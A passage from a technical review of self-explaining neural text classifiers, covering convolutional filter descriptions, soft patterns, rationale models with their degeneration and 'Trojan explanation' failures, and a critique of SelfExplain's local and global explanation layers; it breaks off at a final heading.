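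"Go wrong" counts as positive because Yelp reviewers mostly write "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong". But the filter covers only three words, so it scores "go wrong when" without the word before "go". The trigram scores 3.97 + 4.12 − 0.40 = 7.69 wherever it occurs, even in a warning about what can go wrong when you book late. A list of the filter's top few n-grams would probably show only the larger group, and a reader would conclude that the filter detects emphatic praise. The explanation of a single review might then highlight "go wrong when" as evidence for "positive", which looks like a mistake but is faithful to the model's computation.

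Filters can also rule phrases out. Another Elec filter scores "is extremely useful" at 9.50 but "is not useful" at only 2.86, because "not" in the second position has a term of −3.40. Such a low score can strongly affect the label, since it may be why a positive filter contributed nothing. But tracing back the top n-grams won't reveal it if a different n-gram scores highest. Linear classifiers had the same problem, where half of a sufficient reason was a word that the review didn't contain. Jacovi and colleagues find these *negative n-grams* by changing one or more words of a high-scoring n-gram until it falls below the threshold. They propose listing them in each filter's description and marking them in explanations of single texts.

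These analyses are all done after training, on a network whose structure is transparent. The network uses the weights and pooled n-grams to compute its label, but it does not output thresholds, groups or negative n-grams with that label. Whether it counts as self-explaining depends on how strictly the term is defined. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) proves that a convolutional network with a linear final layer meets a formal definition of a self-explainable model. The weights for each label act as a prototype, a reference vector to which the network compares the input. The proof assumes average pooling, where scoring the average of all positions is the same as averaging their scores. It does not carry over directly to max-pooling, because each filter's top score may come from a different place in the text.

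### Switching off filters by hand

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) tested its descriptions of filters on people, which Jacovi and colleagues had not done, and used people's judgements to change the classifier. The researchers trained networks with 30 filters and displayed each filter as a cloud of the n-grams it had selected from the training texts. Ten crowd workers judged which label, if any, each cloud suggested. The researchers could then disable filters whose clouds seemed irrelevant or suggested the wrong label, and retrain the final layer.

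In a first experiment, the researchers sorted the filters into three groups of ten by the workers' ratings. On restaurant reviews, disabling the best-rated group hurt performance more than disabling the middle one, and disabling the worst-rated group slightly improved the F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On a task with four product categories, disabling the worst-rated group slightly hurt performance. People could evidently learn something from the word clouds about how much each filter mattered.

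They then used the task from the LIME paper, separating posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Many of the word clouds for atheism contained names of people who posted in the newsgroup, such as "Keith" and "Schneider". Based on the workers' answers, they disabled an average of 14.33 of the 30 filters over three networks. F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on websites about the two subjects. Explanations of single posts had already exposed this kind of problem, but the filter descriptions also gave people a way to fix it, since disabling a filter affects every text.

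Mixed filters were harder to handle. One task was to decide whether a short biography described a surgeon or a nurse, and the researchers wanted to stop the classifier from using gender. The workers kept filters that had picked phrases such as "his surgical expertise", because surgery is relevant to the task. Removing the filters they rejected reduced the gap between the sexes in both false positives and false negatives. The gap narrowed further when one annotator removed every filter whose prominent n-grams included a gendered word, but F1 fell from 0.950 to 0.933. On a dataset of abusive posts, following the workers' judgements made the gender bias worse. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledge that a filter is difficult to disable when some of its patterns are useful and others harmful, a difficulty the "go wrong" filter already suggested.

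### Soft patterns and linear regions

Two other designs aim to be readable from the start. One changes the detectors and the other changes the layers that combine their scores.

*SoPa* (Schwartz, Thomson and Smith, 2018) replaces filters with *soft patterns*, which can match phrases of varying length. A soft pattern is a chain of states, and matching a phrase means moving from the first state to the last. Each step either uses up a word and moves forward, uses up a word and stays in the same state, or moves forward without using a word. Every step has a score between 0 and 1, which depends on the word's embedding if the step uses a word and is fixed for that state if it doesn't. A phrase's score is the product of the step scores along its highest-scoring path, and a document's score is that of its highest-scoring phrase.

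In one of their examples, a pattern with five states matches "funniest and most likeable book" by staying in the same state for "most". Suppose each of the four forward moves scores 0.9 and staying put scores 0.6. The phrase then scores 0.9⁴ × 0.6 ≈ 0.39, while "funniest and likeable book" would score 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. So an inserted word lowers the score without preventing a match. If we remove the options to stay put and to skip, and add scores instead of multiplying them, we get an ordinary convolutional filter.

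The model-level explanation lists the five training phrases that score highest for each pattern. One pattern trained on movie reviews matches "mesmerizing portrait of a" and "engrossing portrait of a", and another matches lengths of time such as "five minutes". A list of top phrases can miss a second family of phrases, as it could for the Yelp filter. The model is also harder to interpret because Schwartz and colleagues pass the pattern scores through a small neural network with a hidden layer, so a pattern no longer has a fixed weight for each label. The effect of "five minutes" on the prediction may depend on which other patterns match.

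For a single document, they set one pattern's score to zero at a time, record how much the output changes, and display the best-matching phrases of the patterns with the largest effects. This tests the actual computation, but like comprehensiveness, it assigns a pattern little importance when another pattern supplies the same evidence.

SoPa was more accurate than a convolutional network on movie reviews (85.6% against 82.2%) and about level on product reviews (90.5% against 90.2%). The options to stay put and to skip explain little of the difference, since removing both from a variant that adds scores raised accuracy on movie reviews slightly, from 84.8% to 85.0%. Schwartz and colleagues present six patterns and five training documents as illustrations, but report no test of whether the explanations are faithful or useful to readers.

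In *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2021) keep ordinary filters and add a hidden layer that they can convert into linear models. Each hidden unit outputs either zero or a linear function of the pooled scores. As long as the same units are active, the layer is linear, so the space of pooled scores divides into regions, each with its own weights.

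Those weights can be wrong outside their region. Suppose a classifier has one filter with pooled score p, one hidden unit h = max(0, p − 1), and a final score of p − 2h. If p is below 1, the final score is p, so the filter's weight is +1. If p is above 1, the final score is 2 − p, so the weight is −1. The filter supports the label in one region and opposes it in the other, so a table of weights for one region gives the wrong sign in the other.

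A layer with k hidden units can have up to 2ᵏ regions. Zhao and colleagues' network, with 150 filters and 30 hidden units, had 621 regions after training on 20,000 Yelp reviews. A mild penalty on large weights cut this to 25, and a stronger one cut it to six, with no real loss of accuracy (90.67% against 90.7%). Three of the six regions contained only one test review each.

Applying the linear models from the three large regions to all 10,000 test reviews shows how local their weights are. The model from the first region got 90.67% right, as many as the whole network. The model from the second region, where nearly all reviews are positive, got 68.58%, and the one from the third, where nearly all are negative, got 81.20%. But each of the three would rank a random positive review above a random negative one at least 96% of the time. This suggests that the weights were similar in effect and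 that the constant added to them accounted for most of the difference in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues then merged the regions into one. They also trained a network with no hidden layer, which got 90.84% right. The classifier didn't need the regions for this dataset, and removing them restores a single set of weights for all texts.

Their evidence for the explanations is a set of tables showing which n-grams the highest-weighted filters picked in the most positive and most negative reviews. They define a filter's importance by its weight alone, ignoring its score on the text, so its importance is the same for every review in a region and only the n-grams vary. In the merged model, one strongly negative filter picked "rude" in three of the five most negative reviews, but "school" and "high" in the other two. "School" and "high" look like accidental picks, but readers can't check this because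 the tables give neither scores nor thresholds.

### Filters since 2021

Weighted automata, the formalism behind soft patterns, were used beyond classification in *The Role of Interpretable Patterns in Deep Learning for Morphology* (2020), which compares the word fragments that SoPa's patterns match in different grammatical tasks. *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression* (2024) uses them in a model for health data.

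*Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (Ayers, Sanford and colleagues, 2024) applies filter analysis to social science. It uses filters to discover which phrases affect an outcome, so that researchers can test those phrases in experiments, and it adds a penalty that discourages filters from duplicating one another. The first dataset contains 28,386 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, labelled by whether a moderation tool flagged them for containing a blacklisted phrase. Because the tool reports which phrase, the dataset allows an unusually direct check of model-level explanations. The network was 87% accurate, and its filters clearly pointed to at least five of the most common blacklisted phrases. A linear classifier over n-grams recovered three, and the topics from an older method did not clearly match any.

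This checks the filters against what caused the labels rather than against what the network does, but a network that predicts well from the right phrases is probably using them. The second dataset gives less assurance. The task was to predict whether a company responded to a consumer complaint on time, and accuracy was 76%. About 75% of the sampled complaints had a timely response, so always predicting "timely" would do nearly as well. Ayers and colleagues interpret one filter as detecting contractions such as "'ve" and "'m", and sensibly treat such findings as suggestions for later experiments.

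The network of Ayers and colleagues also weakens the link between a filter and the n-gram displayed for it, because it takes its embeddings from BERT, a pretrained language network in which a word's embedding depends on the surrounding text. In the networks of Jacovi and colleagues, a trigram has the same score wherever it appears, but with BERT, words outside the trigram can change its score. Ayers and colleagues warn that nobody can confirm that the embedding encodes the context a reader infers.

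Plain convolutional classifiers are still used as components. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses 300 filters of two to four words to detect hate speech in Bangla. *Minerva* (2026), which trains language models for cybersecurity analysis, screens responses for reasoning quality with a network that has 384 filters for each of three widths and reached 82.6% accuracy on validation data. Describing that network completely in the manner of Jacovi and colleagues would take 1,152 entries, one for each filter, and many would contain more than one group of n-grams. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues considered even 768 features a great deal of work for people to inspect.

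## Rationale models: the words are known, the reason for choosing them is not

Rationale models, the two-stage classifiers mentioned earlier, restrict the network's input, so they don't need a list of what each filter detects. A *selector* reads the whole text and picks the rationale, and a *predictor* computes the label from the rationale alone. Both networks can be arbitrarily complex.

### Training a selector without example rationales

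Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, showed how to train the pair from labelled texts alone, without anyone marking which words matter. Let x be a text, y its correct output, and z a list of zeros and ones, with zₜ = 1 if the selector picks word t. The cost of a selection is

cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where enc(z, x) is the predictor's output on the selected words. The squared error rewards accuracy. The λ₁ term charges for every selected word, and the λ₂ term charges each time the selection starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words.

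The lamp review from earlier reads "Looks nice, but the hinge broke after two days. Avoid." A rationale of "broke" and "Avoid" has two words and four starts or stops. In their main experiment, Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and made λ₂ twice as large. With λ₁ = 0.0003, the penalty is 2 × 0.0003 for the words plus 4 × 0.0006 for the starts and stops, which is 0.003. If the correct output is 0 and the predictor gives 0.1, the squared error is 0.01 and the total loss is 0.013.

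Neural networks normally learn by small adjustments. Training works out how the cost would respond to a tiny change in each parameter (each learned number) and moves the parameter accordingly. This fails for a selector that makes yes-or-no choices, because a tiny change in a parameter usually leaves the selection as it was. Lei and colleagues therefore have the selector output probabilities, and they minimise the *expected* cost over all selections. A beer review of 145 words, about the average in their data, has more than 10⁴³ possible selections, so they draw a few at random and use them to estimate

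∂E[cost] / ∂θ = E[cost(z, x, y) · ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ]

where θ stands for the selector's parameters. Each update makes the drawn selections less probable in proportion to their cost, so cheap selections gain on expensive ones. The estimates are noisy, since the cost belongs to a whole selection and doesn't show which word was at fault.

The beer reviews come with separate ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects, and in 994 of them people had marked which aspect each sentence covers. When the model predicted the appearance rating, 96.3% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model that picked words by attention weight. For palate the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%. This is good evidence that the selector finds the right topic, but the measure presumably counts any token from the right sentence as correct, even a full stop.

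### Smoother selection and separate training

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, avoid the noisy estimates by letting a word be partly selected. For each word, the selector sets two numbers, a and b, that shape a probability distribution between 0 and 1. The model draws k from that distribution, stretches the range slightly at both ends and cuts off the overhang:

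h = min(1, max(0, 1.2k − 0.1))

The model then multiplies the word's embedding by h. Any k below about 0.083 removes the word completely, and any k above about 0.917 keeps it whole. With a = b = 0.5, the word is removed with probability 0.16, kept whole with probability 0.21, and partly kept otherwise. A small change in a or b now usually changes h only slightly, so ordinary training works. Bastings and colleagues can also set a target share of text to select, and training adjusts the penalty until the model meets it.

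The model scored 98.1% on the appearance test and 89.8% on the palate test. On film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, it reached 45.8% accuracy using about 40% of the words. A version trained by random sampling reached 42.2%, and a network that used all the words reached 47.4%.

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) trains the selector and predictor separately. Its pipeline, FRESH, first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts. It then scores each word, either by the classifier's attention weight or by how strongly the classifier's output responds to small changes in the word's embedding. FRESH keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, and trains a new classifier on only that text. The scores need not be faithful explanations of the first classifier, because they are used only to choose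 words for the second.

The table shows F1, averaged over the labels, for the best version of each method. The middle columns show results from the paper's reruns of the two earlier designs, with BERT added.

| Task and share of text kept | Full text | Random draws (2016) | Partial selection (2019) | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences, 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
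| News topics, 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Findings of medical trials, 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of long film reviews, 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | not reported | 0.94 |
| Whether an answer fits a passage, 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

FRESH's score also varied less over repeated training runs. On the film-review sentences, it stayed between 0.80 and 0.82, while the random-draw model's score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. Both older models tended to select either every word or none, so Jain and colleagues fixed the length of their selections at test time, which may have lowered their accuracy somewhat.

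They then asked people to guess the label from the rationale alone. People guessed correctly on 92% of the long film reviews when FRESH chose the passages, only 8 percentage points more than the 84% they got right with random passages of the same length.

### What the design guarantees

The predictor receives only the selected words, so rewriting the rest of the review doesn't change the label as long as the selection stays the same. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this property "certification of exclusion". It requires the predictor to process the selected words from scratch. If the predictor instead received embeddings that the selector's network had already mixed with their context, those embeddings would carry information from the unselected words.

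But the selector reads the whole review, so rewriting the unselected words can change which words the predictor sees, and therefore the label. The guarantee covers only the predictor, not the classifier as a whole. One reason Jain and colleagues give for wanting faithful explanations is to know whether a model exploits gender. A rationale without gendered words does not rule this out, since the selector may have used such words to choose the rationale.

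"Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction" also acknowledges that FRESH does not readily explain why it selected a given rationale, and that nobody clearly understands how the predictor uses it.

Rationale models also lack a model-level explanation. A selector can pick "broke" in one review and skip it in the next, and the model contains no readable rule for when it does either. A convolutional filter, by contrast, gives "is not useful" the same score in every review if its embeddings ignore context. Lei and colleagues describe rationales as explanations that may vary substantially from one text to another. Bastings and colleagues tallied the selections and found that their model dropped relatively more neutral words than the random-draw version, but such a tally only summarizes the selector's choices on one dataset and can't be used to predict which words it will pick next.

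### A comma for "negative", a full stop for "positive"

Suppose every review contains at least one comma and one full stop, and the selector can classify reviews by itself. It classifies the lamp review as negative and picks the comma. For a favourable review, it picks a full stop. The predictor, trained alongside the selector, learns that a comma means "negative" and a full stop means "positive".

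If the selector always classifies correctly, so does the pair. Sufficiency is also perfect, because the predictor only ever receives the comma, so removing the rest of the text changes nothing. The length and discontinuity penalties for the comma total 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0015, half the total for "broke" and "Avoid". Comprehensiveness may not reveal the trick either. If we delete the comma and give the predictor the rest, which contains two full stops, it may switch to "positive", making the comma look indispensable.

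The comma is on the computation path, and replacing it with a full stop flips the label, but a reader learns nothing about the review from it. "Broke" and "Avoid" influenced the label inside the selector, whose computation nobody can see.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this failure *degeneration*. Their examples are the punctuation code and a code that selects the first word of the text for one label and the last word for the other. In an example that Liu and colleagues say they cherry-picked, a trained model's rationale for a favourable review of a beer's appearance was a single full stop.

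A code can also use sensible words. Yu and colleagues trained the 2016 model on descriptions of how beers look, with strict limits on length, and it tended to select colours, such as "dark-brown/black color", which seem a reasonable basis for judging a beer's appearance. But most of these descriptions open with the colour, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector divided the colours into two groups and used one group for each label. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a network that read the full text, which suggests that the code carried over poorly to new reviews. Only a pattern across many reviews could have raised this suspicion, and the classifier doesn't supply that model-level evidence.

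In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call a rationale a *Trojan explanation* if it carries information in a way its readers would not expect. To look for such information, they gave a separate classifier only the positions of the selected words and had it predict the rationale model's label. On IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right 69.1% of the time for the 2016 model and 54.2% for FRESH. On shorter film-review texts, the figures were 59.7% for the 2016 model, 52.2% for FRESH and 62.8% for the model of Bastings and colleagues.

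The list of positions also reveals the text's length, which alone could help a little, but length can hardly explain the 15-point gap on IMDB because both models classified the same kind of text. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the predictor does not necessarily use the signal.

They also predicted the labels from simple counts, such as the number of commas, full stops and capital letters. On IMDB, counts from the whole text gave 51.2% and counts from the text selected by the 2016 model gave 57.8%, so selection made these counts more informative about the label. With FRESH, the figure rose only to 52.5%. This fits the way FRESH trains, because its selector is not rewarded for signalling to the predictor. FRESH's predictor can still learn from any accidental regularity in the selections, however, and on the medical trials the positions of FRESH's selections predicted the label better than those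 of the 2016 model (38.9% against 33.5%, with chance at 33.3%).

### Making codes harder to use

Yu and colleagues add a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. The selector pays a penalty unless this network does worse than the main predictor by a margin m:

penalty = max(0, L_p − L_c + m)

Here L_p is the predictor's loss (its prediction error) and L_c is the complement predictor's loss. In the punctuation example, the words left out include "broke" and "Avoid", so the complement predictor predicts well and the selector is penalized.

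They tested this on a selector that is especially prone to coding because it receives the label that an ordinary classifier predicts from the full text. On descriptions of a beer's appearance, the model was 87.0% accurate, about the same as a network given the full text. But a classifier trained on the words the model had not selected reached 85.8%, so the rationales had left out most of the evidence. Adding the complement predictor lowered these figures to 85.3% and 73.6%. The rationales were now more complete and the model only slightly less accurate, though a good deal of evidence still lay outside the rationales.

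*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out a loophole in this remedy. A selector can pick all the relevant words and also include the signal. For example, it might select "broke", "Avoid" and the comma, and the predictor might use only the comma. The rationale would then look better but be just as misleading.

Liu and colleagues examine how a code can arise even in clean data. They trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy, so its choices were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments was about 95% accurate at telling whether the reviewer liked the beer's aroma. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contain little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

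That conclusion seems premature. The first predictor did much worse on reviews it had not trained on, which we would also expect if it had memorised its training fragments. The second was trained only on full reviews, so 58% may understate how much sentiment the fragments contain. The experiment does show that high accuracy during training is not evidence of a meaningful rationale.

Their remedy is an *attacker*, a second selector that picks words that make the predictor give the wrong label. In the punctuation example, it would pick a full stop from the lamp review, and the predictor would predict "positive". Training then teaches the predictor to give every label the same probability when it receives the attacker's selection. Once a full stop no longer affects the prediction, picking one no longer helps the original selector. Liu and colleagues argue mathematically that if the predictor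 relies on a pattern unrelated to the label in the original data, a sufficiently flexible attacker can always find it. They report that the method significantly outperformed recent rationale models on six text datasets and two graph datasets, and that it matched or outperformed an eight-billion-parameter Llama language model.

Larger pretrained networks do not appear to solve the problem. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that degeneration is more severe with BERT than with an older recurrent network. Its explanation is that BERT's representations of different parts of a text are more strongly correlated, so words about a beer's aroma or palate become associated with the label for its appearance.

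### Relevant words, chosen for another reason

Even without meaningless codes, some selectors show relevant words but choose the label for other reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that praises a history of Iran and is "disappointed" only that the film is so short. The selector has learned from its training data that "Iran" goes with negative reviews. It has also learned to imitate human rationales, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason. So it chooses "negative" because of "Iran" but gives "disappointed" as the rationale. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the label positive, although "Iran" was never in the rationale.

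Training on human rationales makes this failure more likely, since it rewards the selector for showing acceptable words. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical problem in its own right, because it can make an objectionable decision look like an innocent mistake.

Zheng and colleagues show how to build such a model deliberately. They start with an ordinary, opaque classifier that labels the full text. A selector then picks the three most positive words if the label was positive, or the three most negative if it was negative, and a predictor learns to reproduce the label from those three words. Readers would probably find the rationales convincing, but the opaque classifier has made every decision. A single network can even learn to imitate the classifier and the selector together, which gives the model the same structure as any other rationale model.

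A selector can leave out an important feature even when it doesn't make the decision itself. *Hide&Seek* (2026) studies *switch features*, which determine which other features matter. Suppose the right label depends on brightness for a lamp and on noise for a fan. If the selector passes on only the brightness score for lamps and only the noise score for fans, the predictor can infer the product type from which score it receives. The length penalty then favours leaving the type out, even though the type determines which score matters. *Hide&Seek* shows that two established methods, L2X and INVASE, can still have this leakage, because the selection that minimises their training loss is not the one that minimises the quantity they are meant to minimise.

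### Whether rationale models are interpretable

Zheng and colleagues argue that a rationale is an explanation only if people also understand how the selector chose it. Otherwise, accepting the rationale at face value is little different from accepting the label that way. They tested how predictable selectors are by replacing single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". People checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged, and that the old rationale would still be suitable in all 91.

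They trained one model with partial selection and one with random draws, and counted only word replacements that left the predicted label the same. The rationale changed after 33.5% of replacements in the partial-selection model and 22.6% in the random-draw model. In the random-draw model, 78.3% of the changes were at the replaced word, but in the partial-selection model only 29.6% were. The rest affected other words, often five or more positions away.

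They then showed graduate students with machine-learning experience ten examples of how a model's selections changed. The students had to tell the real selections from mismatched ones for each of 20 new sentence pairs. The students got 45 of 80 answers right, and guessing would have given about 40.

These experiments are weaker than the argument they support. Even a perfectly understandable model, such as one that always picked the strongest sentiment word, would change its rationale if someone replaced that word. Changes far from the replaced word are more troubling. The student test was small, and participants had to predict tiny differences after only ten examples. People might do better at predicting the broad outline of a rationale.

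Jain and colleagues defend rationale models with a narrower claim, that the rationale is faithful because the predictor had no other text, however complex the predictor may be. This is true and useful in practice. When a classifier makes a mistake, a developer can see whether the selector left out the evidence or the predictor misclassified it, provided that the selector's choice of words is not a code for the label. Liu and colleagues go further and describe the aim as explaining how a text relates to its true label, not why a particular model gave its output. On that view, the lone full stop is a failure even though it is faithful to the predictor, because full stops are unrelated to a beer's appearance.

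Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. In their *predict-select-verify* design, the predictor labels the full text, a selector then picks some words, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same label on those words alone. The selector cannot influence the label, so it cannot secretly make the classification decision, and the classifier loses no accuracy. But the label is no longer computed from the selected words, and the check shows only that they would have been enough to produce it. For example, if the predictor labels any uninformative input "negative", a single comma would pass the check as the rationale for any text labeled negative.

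Zheng and colleagues object that running the predictor on fragments may produce arbitrary outputs, although Jacovi and Goldberg train theirs partly on randomly chosen fragments to prepare it. Zheng and colleagues also want the rationale to come before the prediction, from a selector that gathers evidence without first predicting the label. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that this could work if the selector had no access to the classification task, but in 2020 they knew of no model that met this condition.

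Zheng and colleagues' construction shows that the two-stage structure alone cannot make a classifier interpretable. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a selector that has already determined the label when it picks the words. Finding out whether an unselected word such as "Iran" mattered requires changing the word and rerunning both networks, and that test works just as well on a classifier that offers no rationale.

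## SelfExplain: one classifier with a local and a global explanation layer

In *SELFEXPLAIN*, Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) add two explanation layers next to a text classifier's output. The *local* layer scores phrases in the sentence, and the *global* layer retrieves phrases from the training texts. To their knowledge, theirs was the first self-explaining neural text classifier to offer both kinds of explanation. The classifier uses the whole sentence, unlike a rationale model, which hides part of the text from the network that predicts the label.

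### Three predictions from one sentence

SelfExplain starts from a pretrained network, either RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) or XLNet. The network turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context, and it also produces one vector u_S for the whole sentence. The label comes from that sentence vector:

l_Y = softmax(W_y g(u_S) + b_y)

Here g replaces negative numbers with zero, and W_y and b_y are learned.

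A parser then divides the sentence into nested grammatical phrases. "The hinge broke after two days", for example, contains "the hinge", "broke after two days", "after two days" and "two days". The vector u_j of phrase j is the average of its words' vectors. If c is the predicted label, the local layer gives the phrase a relevance score r_j in three steps:

t_j = g(u_j) − g(u_S)

s_j = softmax(W_v t_j + b_v)

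r_j = l_Y[c] − s_j[c]

Rajagopal and colleagues interpret s_j as the label probabilities without the phrase's contribution. Suppose the classifier assigns "negative" a probability of 0.90. If the "negative" entry of s_j is 0.55 for the phrase "broke after two days" and 0.85 for "two days", subtracting these values from 0.90 gives relevance scores of 0.35 and 0.05.

But the layer doesn't delete anything from the sentence. It computes s_j with its own weights, W_v, and training never compares s_j with the classifier's output on a sentence that lacks the phrase. The sentence and phrase vectors also both contain information from the other words, so subtracting one from the other can't cleanly remove a phrase. The formula subtracts the sentence from the phrase, the reverse of what one would expect. The learned weights can compensate for the sign, but it is hard to see why the result should equal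 the effect of a deletion.

The global layer draws on a store of every phrase in the training set. Each phrase has a vector q, the average of its words' embeddings. For a new sentence, the layer retrieves the K phrases (5 or 10 in the main experiments) with the highest cosine similarity to the sentence vector:

d(u_S, q) = (u_S · q) / (‖u_S‖ ‖q‖)

This is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Rajagopal and colleagues call the retrieved phrases the most "influential" ones, but the formula measures only similarity. Influence functions, a post-hoc method they use as a baseline, estimate how the output would change if a training example had more or less weight during training. A phrase can be very similar to a sentence even if removing the phrase from the training data would not change the label.

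Each explanation layer also predicts a label of its own. The local layer uses a weighted sum of the s_j, and the global layer uses a weighted sum of the retrieved phrase vectors:

l_G = softmax(W_u g(Σ w_k q_k) + b_u)

Training penalises errors in all three predictions, with a joint loss of

L = L_Y + αL_G + βL_L

where L_Y, L_G and L_L are the losses for the main output, the global layer and the local layer. In the reported accuracy results, α and β are both 0.1.

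### Neither layer affects the label

The formula for l_Y uses neither the relevance scores nor the retrieved phrases, so deleting both explanation layers after training would not change the label or its probability for any sentence. The layers do influence training, because the joint loss adjusts the network that all three predictions share, but this influence does not give any particular phrase a role in computing a particular label.

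Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) warn in their survey, *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, that a predictor given both the input and an explanation can ignore the explanation. SelfExplain's main output layer doesn't receive the explanation.

Nor does the global layer describe the classifier as a whole. It retrieves a separate set of phrases for each sentence, as these film-review examples from the paper show:

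| Sentence | Top phrases from the sentence | Phrases from the training texts |
|---|---|---|
| "the iditarod lasts for days - this just felt like it did" | "for days" | "exploitation piece", "heart attack" |
| "suffers from the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative" | "comprehensible", "the lack of" | "empty theatres", "tumble weed" |
| "nervous breakdowns are not entertaining" | "nervous breakdowns", "are not entertaining" | "mesmerizing portrait" |
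| "very bad" | "very bad" | "held my interest", "intriguing, observant" |

The Iditarod is a long-distance sled-dog race in Alaska, and the reviewer is joking that the film felt just as long. "For days" is a sensible phrase to highlight, since the joke depends on it. "Exploitation piece" and "heart attack" are unpleasant but have nothing to do with length. They don't show how the classifier treats "for days" in other reviews, or which phrases generally make it predict "negative".

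*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the concepts that several methods learn, where each concept is a theme that recurs across many texts. It leaves out SelfExplain because each of SelfExplain's concepts is a single piece of text, so there is nothing to summarise.

Rajagopal and colleagues present the retrieved phrases as stable. In their example, they change the sentence "it's a very charming and often affecting journey" to "it's a charming and often affecting journey of people". The top local phrases change from "often affecting" and "very charming" to "of people" and "charming and often affecting", while the retrieved phrases remain "scenes of cinematic perfection that steal your heart away", "submerged" and "that extravagantly".

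This is one pair of sentences with nearly the same words, so their vectors are probably close and have the same neighbours. Stability also has limited value if the phrases don't explain either sentence, and it is hard to see what "submerged" explains here. An explanation can be stable because it responds to little in the text. In the paper's appendix, the phrase "feel like you ate a reeses without the peanut butter" accompanies two quite different favourable sentences.

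### Accuracy with and without the layers

Adding the layers does not seem to make the classifier less accurate. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences with two sentiment labels, RoBERTa scored 94.8% without SelfExplain's layers and 95.1% with them. XLNet scored 93.4% without them and 94.6% with them. Across five datasets and both networks, accuracy fell only for XLNet on a question-classification task, by 0.2 percentage points.

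Most of the gains are small. On the same question task, RoBERTa's improvement from 97.0% to 97.6% is three more correct answers out of 500. Rajagopal and colleagues also chose the best of several settings for α and β, which can produce a small gain by itself. When they added only the local or only the global layer to RoBERTa, accuracy on SST-2 stayed at 94.8%.

Sun, Wang and colleagues did not find the same gains when they ran SelfExplain with RoBERTa on seven other tasks. It was less accurate than plain RoBERTa on six of them, though usually by less than one percentage point. The largest gap was on news topics, where SelfExplain scored 92.5% and plain RoBERTa 94.1%. Together, the two studies suggest that the layers have little effect on accuracy. Sun, Wang and colleagues did not repeat any of the tests of SelfExplain's explanations, and no other independent group seems to have done so.

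### How retrieved phrases can beat the full text

To test whether the explanations are sufficient, Rajagopal and colleagues used the FRESH procedure, which trains a new BERT classifier on the explanations alone. They kept at most two phrases per sentence. Accuracy was 0.84 with local phrases and 0.93 with retrieved phrases, compared with 0.90 for the full text and 0.81 for words chosen by attention.

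The figures for the full text and the older methods match, to two decimals, the F1 scores that Jain and colleagues had published for FRESH. Rajagopal and colleagues probably took them from there, although they label them accuracy. This discrepancy matters less than the surprising result that two phrases beat the complete sentence.

Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that the retrieved phrases are very relevant and help to disambiguate the sentence. A simpler possibility is that the phrases reveal which label the first classifier predicted. For example, suppose a classifier is right about 95% of sentences and attaches the word "terrific" to every sentence it labels positive and "dreadful" to every other one. A second classifier that sees only these words can match that accuracy. It would beat a weaker network that reads the full text, even though the words don't explain why any sentence received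 its label.

SelfExplain's phrases are more varied than this, but the conditions are similar. SelfExplain retrieves phrases using the same sentence vector it uses to predict the label, and it trains the global layer to predict the label from those phrases. The first classifier is also more accurate than the BERT classifier that reads the full text. A score of 0.93 therefore shows that the retrieved phrases carry information about the label, but not that they influenced it.

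The local phrases at least come from the sentence itself, so 0.84 is some evidence that they contain words relevant to its sentiment. But the choice of phrases can also carry information about the prediction, as it can in a rationale model. The new classifier is trained separately on the phrases, so its success doesn't show that the original classifier relied on them.

The examples in the appendix are another reason to doubt that relevance explains the high score. In six of the 13, the retrieved phrases seem to have the opposite tone to the sentence. For instance, "Too slow, too long and too little happens" comes with "very moving and revelatory footnote". A classifier could still learn to predict labels from such pairings if they were regular enough, but a person would find them misleading. With so few examples, we can't tell how common these mismatches are.

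### Agreement and deletion

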